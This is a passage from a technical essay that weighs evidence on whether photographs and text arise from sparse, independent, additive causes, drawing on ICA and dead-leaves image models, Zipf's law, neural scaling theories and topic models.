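A fairer test uses independent component analysis, which looks for the filters that make the responses as independent as possible. It is close to sparse coding with no noise and as many atoms as dimensions, and it also produces oriented edges on photographs. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much these filters improve on filters that only remove correlations. Earlier estimates had ranged from under 5% to over 100%, so they used the photographs that had given the largest estimate, a set of natural scenes from around Bristol. They took about 40,000 colour patches of 7 by 7 pixels and the same patches in grey.

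Their baseline was a random set of filters. They first transformed the patches so that all the coefficients were uncorrelated and had equal variance. Rotating the coordinate axes in any direction keeps the coefficients uncorrelated. Independent component analysis searches for the best rotation, whereas the baseline used a random one. If photographs are sums of independent heavy-tailed features, the best rotation should perform much better than a random one.

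They used three measures:

- The multi-information is the total statistical dependence among the coefficients, $\sum_k h(y_k) - h(y)$, where $h$ is the entropy. It is zero when the coefficients are independent.
- The average log-loss is the number of bits per coefficient that a model needs, on average, to encode patches it has not seen. Lower is better.
- The rate-distortion curve gives the number of bits needed to store a patch with a given reconstruction error.

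On the first measure, the random filters already removed about 4.07 bits of dependence per coefficient from the colour patches. The edge-like filters removed another 0.13 bits, or 3.2% of the total. The gain was 2.4% for grey patches, and larger patches gave similar figures. On the third measure, the edge-like filters did worse than ordinary principal components, but this reflects how coefficients are stored more than the structure of photographs. The learned patterns are not perpendicular to one another, so rounding their coefficients causes larger errors in the pixels.

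The second measure allowed a comparison with a spherically symmetric model, which doesn't depend on filters. In this model, once correlations are removed, every direction of the patch is equally likely, and only the patch's length, which is essentially its contrast, has its own distribution. That distribution has two adjustable parameters, while the independent-component model for colour had 10,440 by the paper's count.

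| Average log-loss, bits per coefficient | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Random filters | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Independent-component filters | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| Spherically symmetric model | 1.67 | 1.65 |

The two-parameter model performs clearly better in both cases. A Gaussian scale mixture with uncorrelated, equal-variance $u$ is also spherically symmetric, so the shared-contrast explanation predicts new patches better than the independent-feature explanation does.

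Eichhorn and colleagues then tested independence directly. They shuffled each edge-like filter's coefficients separately among the patches, which preserves every histogram but destroys any dependence. If the coefficients had been independent, shuffling would have changed nothing. But when they converted the shuffled coefficients into the responses of random filters, the responses were almost exactly Gaussian, while random filters applied to the real patches gave a Laplace-shaped histogram. This matches the last row of the first table. A random filter adds up many edge coefficients, so its response can stay heavy-tailed only if the coefficients grow and shrink together.

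*Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization* (Lyu and Simoncelli, 2009) explains why a better choice of filters can't remove this dependence. If the density depends only on the length of $x$, rotating the axes leaves it unchanged, because a rotation doesn't change lengths. The Gaussian is the only spherically symmetric distribution with independent coordinates, so if the density isn't Gaussian, no rotation will make the coordinates independent. A nonlinear step can make them independent by stretching or shrinking each patch until the lengths follow the distribution they would have for a Gaussian. For pairs and blocks of nearby filter responses, this removed much more dependence than independent component analysis did.

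So the version of the sparse-feature model with as many atoms as dimensions and independent coefficients is wrong for photographs. I would put less weight on the 3% figure itself.

Nearly all of the dependence in the denominator comes from neighbouring pixels having similar brightness, which any decorrelating filter removes. The edge-like filters' improvement in log-loss over random filters was 59% of the spherical model's for colour images and 31% for grey images, which is no longer negligible.

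The spherical model isn't quite right either. It implies that all filters have histograms of the same shape, but the edge-like filters had heavier tails than the random ones. Their exponents $p$, from fits of the previous section's generalized Laplacian, averaged 0.77 against 1.04 for colour, so edges are special to some degree. The experiment also did not test dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, or sparse features that depend on one another.

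### Objects that cover one another

Contrast mostly describes a photograph, whereas the dead leaves model starts from physical causes. It generates an image by piling up flat, opaque objects at random positions, like leaves on the ground. Each object's size, shape, brightness and texture are independent of the other objects'. Every pixel shows only the topmost object at that point, so its value is not a sum over the objects that overlap there. Vision researchers still use such images, for example in *Ideal Observer for Segmentation of Dead Leaves Images* (2025).

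Pitkow (2010) calculated the model's statistics exactly in *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion*. The calculation starts with the ways a chosen set of pixels can be divided among objects. For a given division, pixels on the same object are correlated, pixels on different objects are independent, and the distribution of brightness can be calculated. Averaging over all possible divisions gives the distribution for the image.

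With two pixels there are only two divisions. Go down the pile from the top until an object covers at least one of the pixels. If it covers both, they show the same object. If it covers only one, the other pixel must show something deeper. Writing $Q_{11}$ for the probability that a random object covers both pixels, and $Q_{10}$ and $Q_{01}$ for the probabilities that it covers only the first or only the second,

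$$P(\text{same object}) = \frac{Q_{11}}{Q_{11} + Q_{10} + Q_{01}}.$$

Suppose the probability that the two pixels lie on the same object is 0.9. Let their difference in brightness be Gaussian, with variance 0.1 if they lie on the same object (because of its texture) and 9.1 if they lie on different ones. The difference then has exactly the same distribution as in the static example, with a kurtosis of 24.9. The same histogram could therefore come from patchy static, independent patterns or opaque objects.

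Two points give a crude histogram, with a narrow peak on a broad base. Pitkow gets a closer match to photographs by noting that a real pixel collects light over a small area, which may contain many objects or few. When many are visible, their brightnesses average out and the filter response tends to be small. When one or two large objects fill the area, the response can be large. Mixing these cases produces smooth heavy tails if objects come in a very wide range of sizes.

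The model also produces the bowtie. A filter that lies across the boundary of an object usually responds strongly. Boundaries are long, so a second filter nearby probably lies across the same one, but the sign of its response depends on how the boundary crosses it. When the first filter responds strongly, the second's average response therefore stays at zero while its spread increases. Pitkow points out that the moon's surface has similar statistics, although craters don't hide one another. A new impact erases the older craters beneath it, so there too a single cause determines each point of the image.

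Dead leaves images clearly fail to reproduce one property of photographs, which look roughly Gaussian after division by the local standard deviation. Pitkow concludes that object boundaries can't cause this property. Shadows, lighting and the varying roughness of surfaces seem more likely causes, since they change the contrast of a whole region at once.

The dead leaves model supports sparse features in the sense that causes are rare and few are present at once, at least in a small patch. When the distance between pixels is about a hundredth of the size of the smallest object, the chance of seeing two objects is on the order of 1 in 100, and the chance of seeing three is on the order of 1 in 10,000. Over a whole image, the number of visible objects depends on how small objects can get. In the version that best resembles photographs, each halving of the size gives four times as many objects,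 so lowering the minimum size adds many more visible ones.

The other two conditions hold less well. Additivity fails completely, as it did for the dog in front of the fence. Independence holds for the objects in the pile but not for the ones a camera sees, because a large object in front hides those behind it.

### Which model fits patches best?

Zoran and Weiss, in *Natural Images, Gaussian Mixtures and Dead Leaves* (2012), compared most of these ideas on the same photographs. They trained nine models on patches of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 pixels from the Berkeley database and scored each by the probability it gave to about 1,000 new patches.

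One of the nine was a Gaussian mixture model with 200 components. To generate a patch, it picks a component with fixed probabilities and draws the patch from that component's Gaussian. Each component has its own covariance matrix, so one might produce smooth patches while another produces patches with a vertical boundary.

This model beat all the others except one by Karklin and Lewicki, which did about as well. Independent component analysis was only slightly better than principal components with Laplace coefficients. A sparse coding model, which adds together independent atoms, did slightly worse with twice as many atoms as dimensions than with equal numbers. This is consistent with Berkes and colleagues' preference for small dictionaries.

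Mixtures with far fewer than 200 components also had an advantage. On the larger patches, a mixture of two components beat independent component analysis, with about 65,000 adjustable parameters in each model. About 16 components were enough to beat the Gaussian scale mixture.

Zoran and Weiss found that both components of the two-component mixture used nearly the same patterns, and that one mostly had larger variances than the other by a constant factor. The model had learned high and low contrast. Mixtures with up to about eight or ten components still learned mostly contrast. Larger mixtures also learned textures and, among their rarest components, boundaries, in which most of the variation lay on one side of an edge. Three of the boundary components that Zoran and Weiss show each accounted for 0.4 to 0.6% of patches.

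They explain the boundaries with a miniature dead leaves model, in which each patch is either "flat" or "edge". A flat patch has one texture with a random contrast and average brightness. An edge patch joins two independent flat patches along a straight line at a random angle and position. Given the line and the contrasts, the patch is Gaussian, and pixels on opposite sides of the line are uncorrelated. The model is therefore a Gaussian mixture, and its edge components closely resemble those learned from photographs.

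Zoran and Weiss then ran independent component analysis on patches from this artificial world. It produced edge-like filters "astonishingly similar" to the ones it learns from photographs, although no patch was a sum of edges. Olshausen and Field had shown that their closely related method recovers additive components when the data contain them. Because independent component analysis finds edges even without such components, the edges it learns from photographs are poor evidence that photographs are sums of edges.

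However, adding occlusion to the texture model gained only about 0.1 bits per pixel on photographs. The resulting miniature model matched a mixture with 32 components but fell well short of the one with 200. Either its textures or its single straight boundaries are too simple, but Zoran and Weiss do not determine which.

In the winning mixture, exactly one of the 200 components is active in each patch, and many are rarely active, so the choice of component is about as sparse as a hidden cause can be. But the components are not independent, because only one can be active at a time, and the active component generates the patch from a full set of nonzero Gaussian coefficients.

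### Sparse features that depend on one another

Sparse features and scale mixtures are partly compatible. A coefficient that is usually zero and otherwise Gaussian is a Gaussian scale mixture whose $z$ is either zero or a fixed number. The two accounts differ in how they relate the values of $z$ within a patch, and many options lie between a single $z$ shared by all atoms and a separate $z$ for each. In *Assignment of Multiplicative Mixtures in Natural Images*, Schwartz, Sejnowski and Dayan use the term "assignment problem" for the task of working out which filter responses share a multiplier.

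Karklin and Lewicki put the sparsity one level up. In their models of 2003 and 2005, which Schwartz and colleagues group with other generative models that coordinate the variances of filters, a second layer of hidden variables controls how strongly the atoms vary:

$$\log \sigma_i^2 = \sum_j B_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of atom $i$'s coefficient, the $v_j$ are hidden variables with a sparse distribution, and the weights $B_{ij}$ are learned from the data. One hidden variable might represent something like grass in the upper half of a patch by raising the variance of all the fine vertical atoms there, without adding any particular pattern. Their 2008 model, the one that tied with the Gaussian mixture, also lets the hidden variables change the correlations between pixels. This model has sparse causes, so its strong performance is good evidence for sparsity at this higher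 level, where the causes are kinds of texture and boundary and their effects are multiplicative.

Garrigues and Olshausen, in *Learning Horizontal Connections in a Sparse Coding Model of Natural Images* (2007), kept additive atoms with exact zeros and gave up independence. Each atom has a switch $s_i$, which is $+1$ when the atom is present and $-1$ when it is absent. The probability of a whole pattern of switches is

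$$p(s) \propto \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, s^{\top} W s + b^{\top} s\right).$$

A negative $b_i$ makes atom $i$ rare. A positive $W_{ij}$ makes atoms $i$ and $j$ tend to occur together, and a negative $W_{ij}$ makes them tend not to. If every $W_{ij}$ is zero, the switches are independent and the model reduces to the spike-and-slab model of the previous section.

They trained it on patches of 16 by 16 pixels with 256 atoms, after dividing each patch by its own standard deviation. This removes the patch's overall contrast, so the substantial dependence that remained must have another source. The strongest positive links joined atoms with similar orientations, and most of the strongest negative links joined atoms with different ones. For a group of ten strongly linked atoms, the model predicted the frequency of each combination of switches more accurately than a model with independent switches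 did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the independent model.

The model also needed only about half as many active atoms as ordinary sparse coding with a Laplace distribution to achieve the same reconstruction quality. But it was no better at removing noise from images or filling in missing parts, even though it had learned dependencies that the ordinary model ignores. Garrigues and Olshausen suspect that noise more easily disrupts a description with so few active atoms.

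## What does Zipf's law imply about the causes of text?

Heavy-tailed histograms of photographs turned out to fit several kinds of cause. Text has an equally famous regularity, Zipf's law, and it raises the same problem. George Zipf described it in books of 1936 and 1949. Count how often each word occurs in a large body of text, and rank the words from the commonest to the rarest. A word's frequency is then roughly proportional to one over its rank:

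$$f(r) = \frac{C}{r^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1.$$

In linguistics, a type is a distinct word and a token is one occurrence of it. A text that contains "the" 500 times has 500 tokens of that type.

In a vocabulary of 50,000 types with $\alpha = 1$, the frequencies must add up to one, so $C = 1/(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{50{,}000}) = 1/11.40 = 0.0877$. The most common word accounts for 8.8% of tokens. The word at rank 1,000 accounts for 0.009%, or one token in 11,400, and the word at rank 50,000 accounts for one in 570,000.

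| Ranks | Number of types | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 26% |
| 11 to 100 | 90 | 20% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 900 | 20% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,001 to 50,000 | 40,000 | 14% |

Most types are therefore rare. The 49,000 types below rank 1,000 make up 98% of the vocabulary, and each accounts for fewer than one in 11,400 tokens. Together they supply about a third of the tokens. As with edges in photographs, rarity depends on the size of the unit. The word at rank 1,000 has about a 4% chance of appearing on a 500-token page but should appear about nine times in a 100,000-token novel.

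### How well the law fits real text

*Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014) reviews the evidence and uses Benoit Mandelbrot's version of the law, which adds a constant of about 2.7 to the rank. In the example above, this lowers the most common word's share from 8.8% to 2.8% and barely changes the share of the word at rank 1,000.

Piantadosi also corrected a flaw in the usual graphs of word frequency against rank. When both measures come from the same text, words that are overcounted by chance also rank higher, so even equally common words would produce a falling curve. Piantadosi therefore randomly split the tokens of a collection of written American English, taking the ranks from one half and the frequencies from the other. A near-Zipfian curve still captured almost all of the variation, but the remaining deviations were systematic, even among the 25 most common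 words, so no simple formula is exactly right.

In single books, the law holds over a narrower range of ranks. In *Explaining Zipf's Law via Mental Lexicon*, Allahverdyan, Deng and Wang (2013) fitted it to three English texts, each with about 1,700 to 2,100 distinct words. It held from about rank 35 to a rank between 230 and 371. Words more frequent than these were mostly grammatical, such as "the", and rarer words occurred only a few times, many of them equally often. In larger collections, Williams, Lessard and colleagues (2014) found in *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words* that the law for words covers at most three to four orders of magnitude before the curve bends.

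The curve also varies less from text to text than the positions of the words on it. Allahverdyan and colleagues compared a religious treatise from 1794 with a romance novella from 1987 and found 83 words that fell within the range where Zipf's law holds in both. Only 12 of those words had about the same rank and frequency in the two texts.

### From rare words to rare causes

The rarity of most words doesn't by itself show that the things that cause people to write them are rare, partly because tokens are sparse by construction. Each position in a text holds exactly one token. If a position is written as a list of 50,000 numbers, with a 1 for the type that is there and a 0 for every other type, the list has 49,999 zeros, whatever produced the text.

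Most types also have to be rare, because their frequencies add up to one. At most 100 types can each account for 1% of tokens or more. If a machine picked words with equal probability, each of the 50,000 would have a frequency of 0.002%. The most common word under Zipf's law is about 4,400 times as frequent as that. So a large vocabulary guarantees rare words even without Zipf's law, which adds a few common ones.

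Rare words can have common causes. Suppose a machine produces each token by flipping 16 fair coins and looking up the pattern of heads and tails in a dictionary of 65,536 words. Each word appears about once in 65,536 tokens. But if the causes are "coin 1 is heads", "coin 2 is heads" and so on, each cause is present for half of the tokens, and an average of eight are present at once.

The coins give every word the same frequency, but another meaningless process produces something close to Zipf's law. In 1957 George Miller pointed out that random typing is enough. Suppose that a monkey presses 26 letter keys and a space bar, all with equal probability, and that each space ends a word. There are 26 possible one-letter words, each with a frequency of 0.14%, and 676 two-letter words, each with a frequency of 0.0053%. Every extra letter multiplies the number of words by 26 and divides the frequency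 of each by 27. The result is a staircase that follows

$$f(r) \propto r^{-\ln 27/\ln 26} \approx r^{-1.01}.$$

The causes here are 27 equally common keys.

Random typing is a bad theory of language. Allahverdyan and colleagues note that it produces large groups of words with the same length and frequency, which normal texts lack. Piantadosi objects that people know whole words and choose them for their meaning, and that meaning predicts frequency. For a list of basic words such as "mother" in 17 languages, the frequencies in one language explained on average 53% of the variance in another (on a logarithmic scale). Random typing would not produce this correlation, because it ignores what words mean.

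But the randomly typing monkey does show that a Zipfian curve is weak evidence about what caused a text. When Piantadosi split English text at every "e" instead of every space, the fragments also had a near-Zipfian distribution.

The other explanations differ greatly in what they assume about causes:

- In Herbert Simon's model of 1955, a writer sometimes introduces a new word and otherwise repeats an earlier one, with a preference for words already used often. Common words become more common by chance. Piantadosi accepts that words do recur in this way, but thinks the likely reason is a hidden topic.
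- Ramon Ferrer i Cancho and Ricard Solé (2003) balanced the effort of speakers against that of listeners. They obtained Zipf's law when a parameter for this balance was about 0.41, but not when it was 0.3 or 0.5. Their model assumes that all meanings are equally common.
- Dmitrii Manin (2008) proposed that words label different levels of a hierarchy of meanings and evolve to avoid synonyms. This cannot be the whole story, because near-Zipfian frequencies also appear among the names of the planets, where language had little choice about what to label.

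Piantadosi concludes that deriving the law is very weak evidence for a theory, since so many theories can do it. The model with equally common meanings is especially relevant here because it produces words that follow Zipf's law from meanings that don't.

### Mixing words of different kinds

Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, offer a more general explanation that does involve hidden causes. It starts from a restatement of the law, which they credit to Thierry Mora and William Bialek. Let $\ell = -\ln P$, where $P$ is a word's probability, so common words have a small $\ell$ and rare words a large one. In the 50,000-word example, $\ell$ runs from 2.4 to 13.3.

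Now pick a random token and ask how likely its $\ell$ is to fall in a narrow interval of width $d\ell$. If the words in that interval occupy $dr$ ranks, and each has probability $e^{-\ell}$, the answer is

$$p(\ell)\,d\ell = e^{-\ell}\,dr.$$

Under Zipf's law $P = C/r$, so $r = C e^{\ell}$ and $dr = C e^{\ell}\,d\ell$. The exponentials cancel, which leaves $p(\ell) = C$, so the distribution of log-probability is flat. The same steps in reverse show that a flat distribution implies Zipf's law. This is why each full tenfold range of ranks in the table has about 20% of the tokens. Each range has ten times as many words as the one before it, but those words are on average about a tenth as likely.

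The distribution doesn't need to be perfectly flat. Aitchison and colleagues derive an exact relation,

$$\ln r = \ell + \ln p_S(\ell),$$

where $p_S$ is a smoothed version of $p$. If $p_S$ is twice as high at one end of the range as at the other, the logarithm of the rank shifts by only 0.69, while $\ell$ itself changes by about 11. A broad distribution is therefore enough for an approximate Zipf's law.

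A hidden variable can produce a broad distribution of word frequencies by mixing narrow ones. Suppose the hidden variable is a word's class, and there are four classes with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 words. Each class supplies a quarter of the tokens, and the words within a class are equally common. A word's frequency is then 2.5%, 0.25%, 0.025% or 0.0025%, depending on its class. No class follows Zipf's law alone, but together their frequencies fall in steps along Zipf's line.

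Aitchison and colleagues argue that parts of speech play this role in English. There are few conjunctions and each is common, whereas there are many nouns and most are rare. To measure the effect, they divided the variance of $\ell$ into a part between the parts of speech and a part within them:

$$\text{explained share} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_z\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid z]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

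Here $z$ is the part of speech, and the numerator is the variance of the average $\ell$ across parts of speech. The explained share was 0.58.

They also report that no single part of speech follows Zipf's law, with the possible exception of verbs. Piantadosi plotted six word categories separately and called most of them fairly Zipfian, though he agreed that pooling the categories accounts for some of the overall fit. They disagree partly because Piantadosi let the exponent and Mandelbrot's constant differ between categories, which is a much easier test to pass than requiring a slope of −1. Since 42% of the variance lies within parts of speech, parts of speech can't be the full explanation.

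If this account is even mostly right, it gives little support to the idea that the features behind text are rare. Part of speech is a hidden variable with few values, and every word takes one of them. "This word is a noun" is true of a large share of the tokens in any text. In the four-class example, each hidden cause is present a quarter of the time, although 99% of the words each have a frequency of 0.025% or less.

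Finding a hidden variable that could produce Zipf's law doesn't prove that it does. Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2014), in *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data*, considered zebrafish antibodies, whose amino acid sequences follow Zipf's law. The sequences vary in length, and there are many more possible long ones than short ones, so the researchers predicted that sequences of any single length would not obey the law. When they checked in the 2016 paper, sequences of a single length did obey it. Length explained less than half the variance in 12 of 14 data sets.

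According to the 2014 paper, Zipf's law does not imply a hidden variable. One can produce the law without one by listing any items in random order and giving each a probability inversely proportional to its position.

### One cause for many elements

A second result seems more directly relevant to independent features. It concerns observations with many elements, such as a record of which of 100 neurons fired at one moment. In this example, the ranked items are complete firing patterns.

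With $n$ neurons there are $2^n$ possible patterns, so the logarithm of the rank covers a range proportional to $n$. For Zipf's law to hold, $\ell$ must be spread over a range that grows just as fast. Let $h(z)$ be the average entropy per neuron when a hidden variable has the value $z$. If one hidden variable affects all the neurons, their entropies rise and fall together, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell) \approx n^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(h(z)\big).$$

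The standard deviation of $\ell$ is then proportional to $n$, as required. If each neuron instead has its own independent hidden variable, the changes mostly cancel and the standard deviation grows only as $\sqrt{n}$.

For example, suppose each neuron's entropy varies smoothly with a standard deviation of 0.2. For 100 neurons, a shared variable gives $\ell$ a standard deviation of about 20, while separate variables contribute about 2. For 10,000 neurons, these become about 2,000 and 20.

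Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, had already shown this for a narrower class of models. In their simplest case, 100 two-state elements share a hidden bias and are independent once that bias is fixed. Zipf's law did not appear when the bias hardly varied. It held almost perfectly when the standard deviation of the bias was 1, and still held at 100, so the mechanism needs no precise tuning. Simulations with 200 elements that responded differently to the hidden variable gave a slope of −1.01.

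The shared contrast described in the previous section is a hidden variable of this kind. One example in the 2014 paper is a Gaussian scale mixture, a set of Gaussian values with a common random variance. So if complete observations follow Zipf's law, this favours a shared cause over many independent ones.

Not every shared cause produces Zipf's law. Aitchison and colleagues describe neurons arranged in a ring, where the hidden variable determines which part of the ring is active but not the total amount of activity. The entropy stays nearly constant, so Zipf's law does not appear.

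None of this explains the frequencies of single words, because a word in a frequency list is one item, not a pattern over $n$ elements. The corresponding observation for text would be a whole passage, but almost every 100-word passage is unique, so we can't rank passages by how often they occur. The theorem therefore doesn't make the word-frequency curve evidence for or against independent features.

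### Are concepts Zipfian too?

The sparse-feature model describes causes such as "the text is about music", so the frequencies of concepts matter more than those of words. Piantadosi's counts come closest to measuring concept frequencies when the world, rather than the language, determines what the words refer to. The names of the months, the planets and the chemical elements all had near-Zipfian frequencies. The frequencies of number words fell faster, roughly as one over the square of the number, in English, Russian and Italian. At that rate, "two" is a quarter as common as "one".

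These results suggest that people mention some things far more often than others. They are weak evidence for an exact law, though, because there are only a handful of planets and twelve months, and a curve with two adjustable parameters can easily fit a short list of decreasing frequencies.

They are also still counts of words. Piantadosi left "lead" and "iron" out of the elements, and "March" and "May" out of the months, because these words have other common meanings. A count of concepts would have to separate the meanings of every ambiguous word, for example by counting "bass" the fish separately from "bass" in music. It would also have to include mentions that use no name, such as "she" for a particular physicist, and facts that a sentence relies on but doesn't state.

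Two of Piantadosi's other findings make it harder to draw conclusions about concepts from word frequencies. Vulgar synonyms also have near-Zipfian frequencies, so words can differ greatly in frequency even when they refer to the same thing. In an experiment, 25 people wrote stories about eight creatures with invented names, such as "Wug" and "Blicket". The instructions treated all eight alike, but the average frequencies of the names followed a near-Zipfian curve. This inequality came from how people told the stories, perhaps because a story needs a main character.

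How rare concepts are also depends on which ones we count. "Animal", "dog" and "poodle" can all describe the same sentence, and each is rarer than the one before. Dividing concepts more finely makes them rarer, much as atoms in the learned dictionaries of image patches became rarer when they split into copies. Without a rule for which concepts to count, the claim that most concepts are rare is nearly as automatic as the claim that most words are.

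### The hypothesis of power-law skills

A different approach infers the frequencies from how language models improve. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and it falls as a power law as the model grows. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that this happens because prediction depends on a long list of separate skills, or "quanta", such as continuing a numbered list. A model either has a skill or lacks it, it learns the most useful skills first, and their frequencies of use follow a power law:

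$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

Suppose that each token depends on just one skill and that learning any skill lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount. After $n$ skills, the avoidable loss that remains comes from all the later ones:

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with $N$ parameters learns a number of skills proportional to $N$, and its excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

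Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha \approx 0.083$ for the Pythia family of models. Skill frequencies should therefore fall as a power law with an exponent of about 1.08, close to Zipf's law. With an $\alpha$ this small, a model would have to learn about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its excess loss.

To look for the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token they computed the gradient, which describes how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that the model used the same mechanism to predict them. Many groups made sense, including one of tokens that continued a number sequence. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of about 1.24.

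Michaud and colleagues estimate that this figure is uncertain by at least 0.2, so it is compatible with 1.08 and many other values. The grouping also assumed that each token needs only one skill, which they considered unrealistic. When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on most individual tokens fell at several sizes instead of just one, which suggests that most tokens draw on several skills, if discrete skills exist.

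Later work has weakened the argument from the loss curve. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the skills model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. It also notes that if skills followed Zipf's law with an exponent of exactly 1, the model would predict an exponent of zero for model size, which clearly disagrees with observation.

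A power law in the loss does not prove that there is a power law in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small language-model-style networks on data without one. The networks predicted the next step of a random walk on a random graph with about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, where all the points were about equally common. The loss still fell as a power law, which fitted better than an exponential curve, with a mean squared error about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for the amount of data.

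Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, explain the effect of more training data without a list of skills. They start from two measurements on text. The correlation between tokens $n$ positions apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$, approaches its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$. With $P$ training tokens, random error in the measured correlations is about $P^{-1/2}$. A model can therefore learn from correlations only up to a distance of about

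$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

Putting this distance into the formula for the remaining uncertainty gives an excess loss proportional to $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$. With no free parameters, the prediction closely matched the learning curves of models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. This doesn't rule out Zipfian skills as a cause, and Cagnetta and colleagues cite proofs that such skills produce power laws in several artificial tasks. But in natural text, the same curve can also arise from how far apart related words are.

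There is also evidence against the assumption that skills are independent. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine language models through training on 91 small tasks. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters. The models usually mastered the combined tasks after their components, and different models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. If one skill builds on another, frequency alone may not determine what a model learns next. However, the researchers chose the tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure how often text requires each skill.

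Researchers still use the hypothesis. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for how model size and the amount of distinct text jointly limit the loss. But the derivation assumes that skill frequencies follow a power law, without measuring them.

### What a frequency list leaves out

If you randomly shuffled all the tokens in a library among its books, keeping each book's length the same, every word would keep its overall frequency, so the library's Zipf curve would not change. But the books would lose their sentences and subjects, and finding "violin" on a page would no longer make "orchestra" more likely to appear there.

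Any conclusion that Zipf's law supports must therefore hold for both libraries. Rarity does, at least for words, and Piantadosi's counts make it plausible for many of the things that words name. Zipf's law does not support the other three conditions, which are that a passage has few causes, that those causes are independent and that their effects add up. All three depend on which words occur together, and the shuffling destroys that information.

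## How many topics or objects does one text or scene contain?

A topic model is a generative model in which each document mixes several topics and each topic is a probability distribution over words. A music topic, for example, gives high probabilities to "opera" and "violin" and a low one to "tax". The model uses information about which words occur together, which a list of word frequencies leaves out. Researchers can use topic models to count the topics in a text, as they count the objects in a photograph. These counts are the most direct evidence on whether only a few features are present at once.

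### How latent Dirichlet allocation generates a text

The standard topic model comes from Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. It generates a document in three steps:

1. Choose the number of words, $N$.
2. Draw the document's topic proportions $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to one. The result might be 70% music, 30% money and almost nothing else.
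3. For each of the $N$ words, pick a topic according to $\theta$, then pick a word from that topic's distribution.

The model ignores word order. To fit it, a computer works backwards from the documents to the topics and proportions that best explain them.

Step 2 controls how many topics a document has. With $K$ topics, the simplest version of the Dirichlet density is

$$p(\theta) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k^{\,a-1}.$$

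The number $a$ is the concentration parameter for each topic. When $a = 1$, all mixtures are equally likely. Smaller values make mixtures dominated by a few topics more likely, and larger values do the same for mixtures in which the topics have similar shares.

The effect is easier to see one word at a time. If $n_k$ of the first $n$ words came from topic $k$, the probability that the next word also comes from it is

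$$\frac{n_k + a}{n + Ka}.$$

Suppose there are 100 topics, and nine of a document's first ten words are about music and one is about money. With $a = 0.01$, the next word is about music with probability 9.01/11, or 82%, and the 98 unused topics have a combined probability of 9%. With $a = 1$, the probability of music falls to 10/110, or 9%, and that of the unused topics rises to 89%.

Multiplying the chances that a topic keeps missing its turn gives the expected number of different topics in $N$ words:

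$$K\left[1 - \prod_{i=0}^{N-1} \frac{Ka - a + i}{Ka + i}\right].$$

| Concentration per topic, $a$ | Topics in 100 words | Topics in 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 37 |
| 1 | 50 | 91 |

(All three rows assume 100 available topics.)

The topic proportions are never exactly zero, so they are compressible rather than sparse. Most topics contribute no words to a document, but only because the document has a limited number of words. Otherwise, the model resembles the sparse-feature model. The topics' word probabilities add together, and their proportions are almost independent, except that they must sum to one.

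### Topics in news articles

Blei and colleagues fitted a model with 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press articles, then used it to analyse a new article of about 140 words on the Hearst Foundation's grants to arts organisations in New York. By the model's estimate, only four topics each accounted for at least one word of the article, and the researchers named them "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education".

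Four out of 100 topics is few, but this is one article, and the topics don't correspond neatly to separate causes of the text. The most probable words in "Education" include "school" and "teachers", but also "Haiti" and the names of two Haitian politicians, "Manigat" and "Namphy". The model also split the words "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" among several topics. Blei and colleagues said in a footnote that they made "no epistemological claims" about topics beyond their usefulness for representing word probabilities.

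A single topic per document is too few. "Latent Dirichlet Allocation" found that a model that allows several topics per document predicted new documents better than one that allows exactly one, both for news articles and for abstracts about nematode worms.

*Fast Learning of Clusters and Topics via Sparse Posteriors* (Hughes and Sudderth, 2016) used a much larger dataset of 1.8 million New York Times articles, as well as smaller sets of Wikipedia articles and machine-learning papers. An algorithm that fits a topic model usually can't determine for certain which topic produced a word, so it gives every topic some share of the responsibility, which is called a dense assignment. Hughes and Sudderth instead allowed each word at most $L$ topics with a nonzero share.

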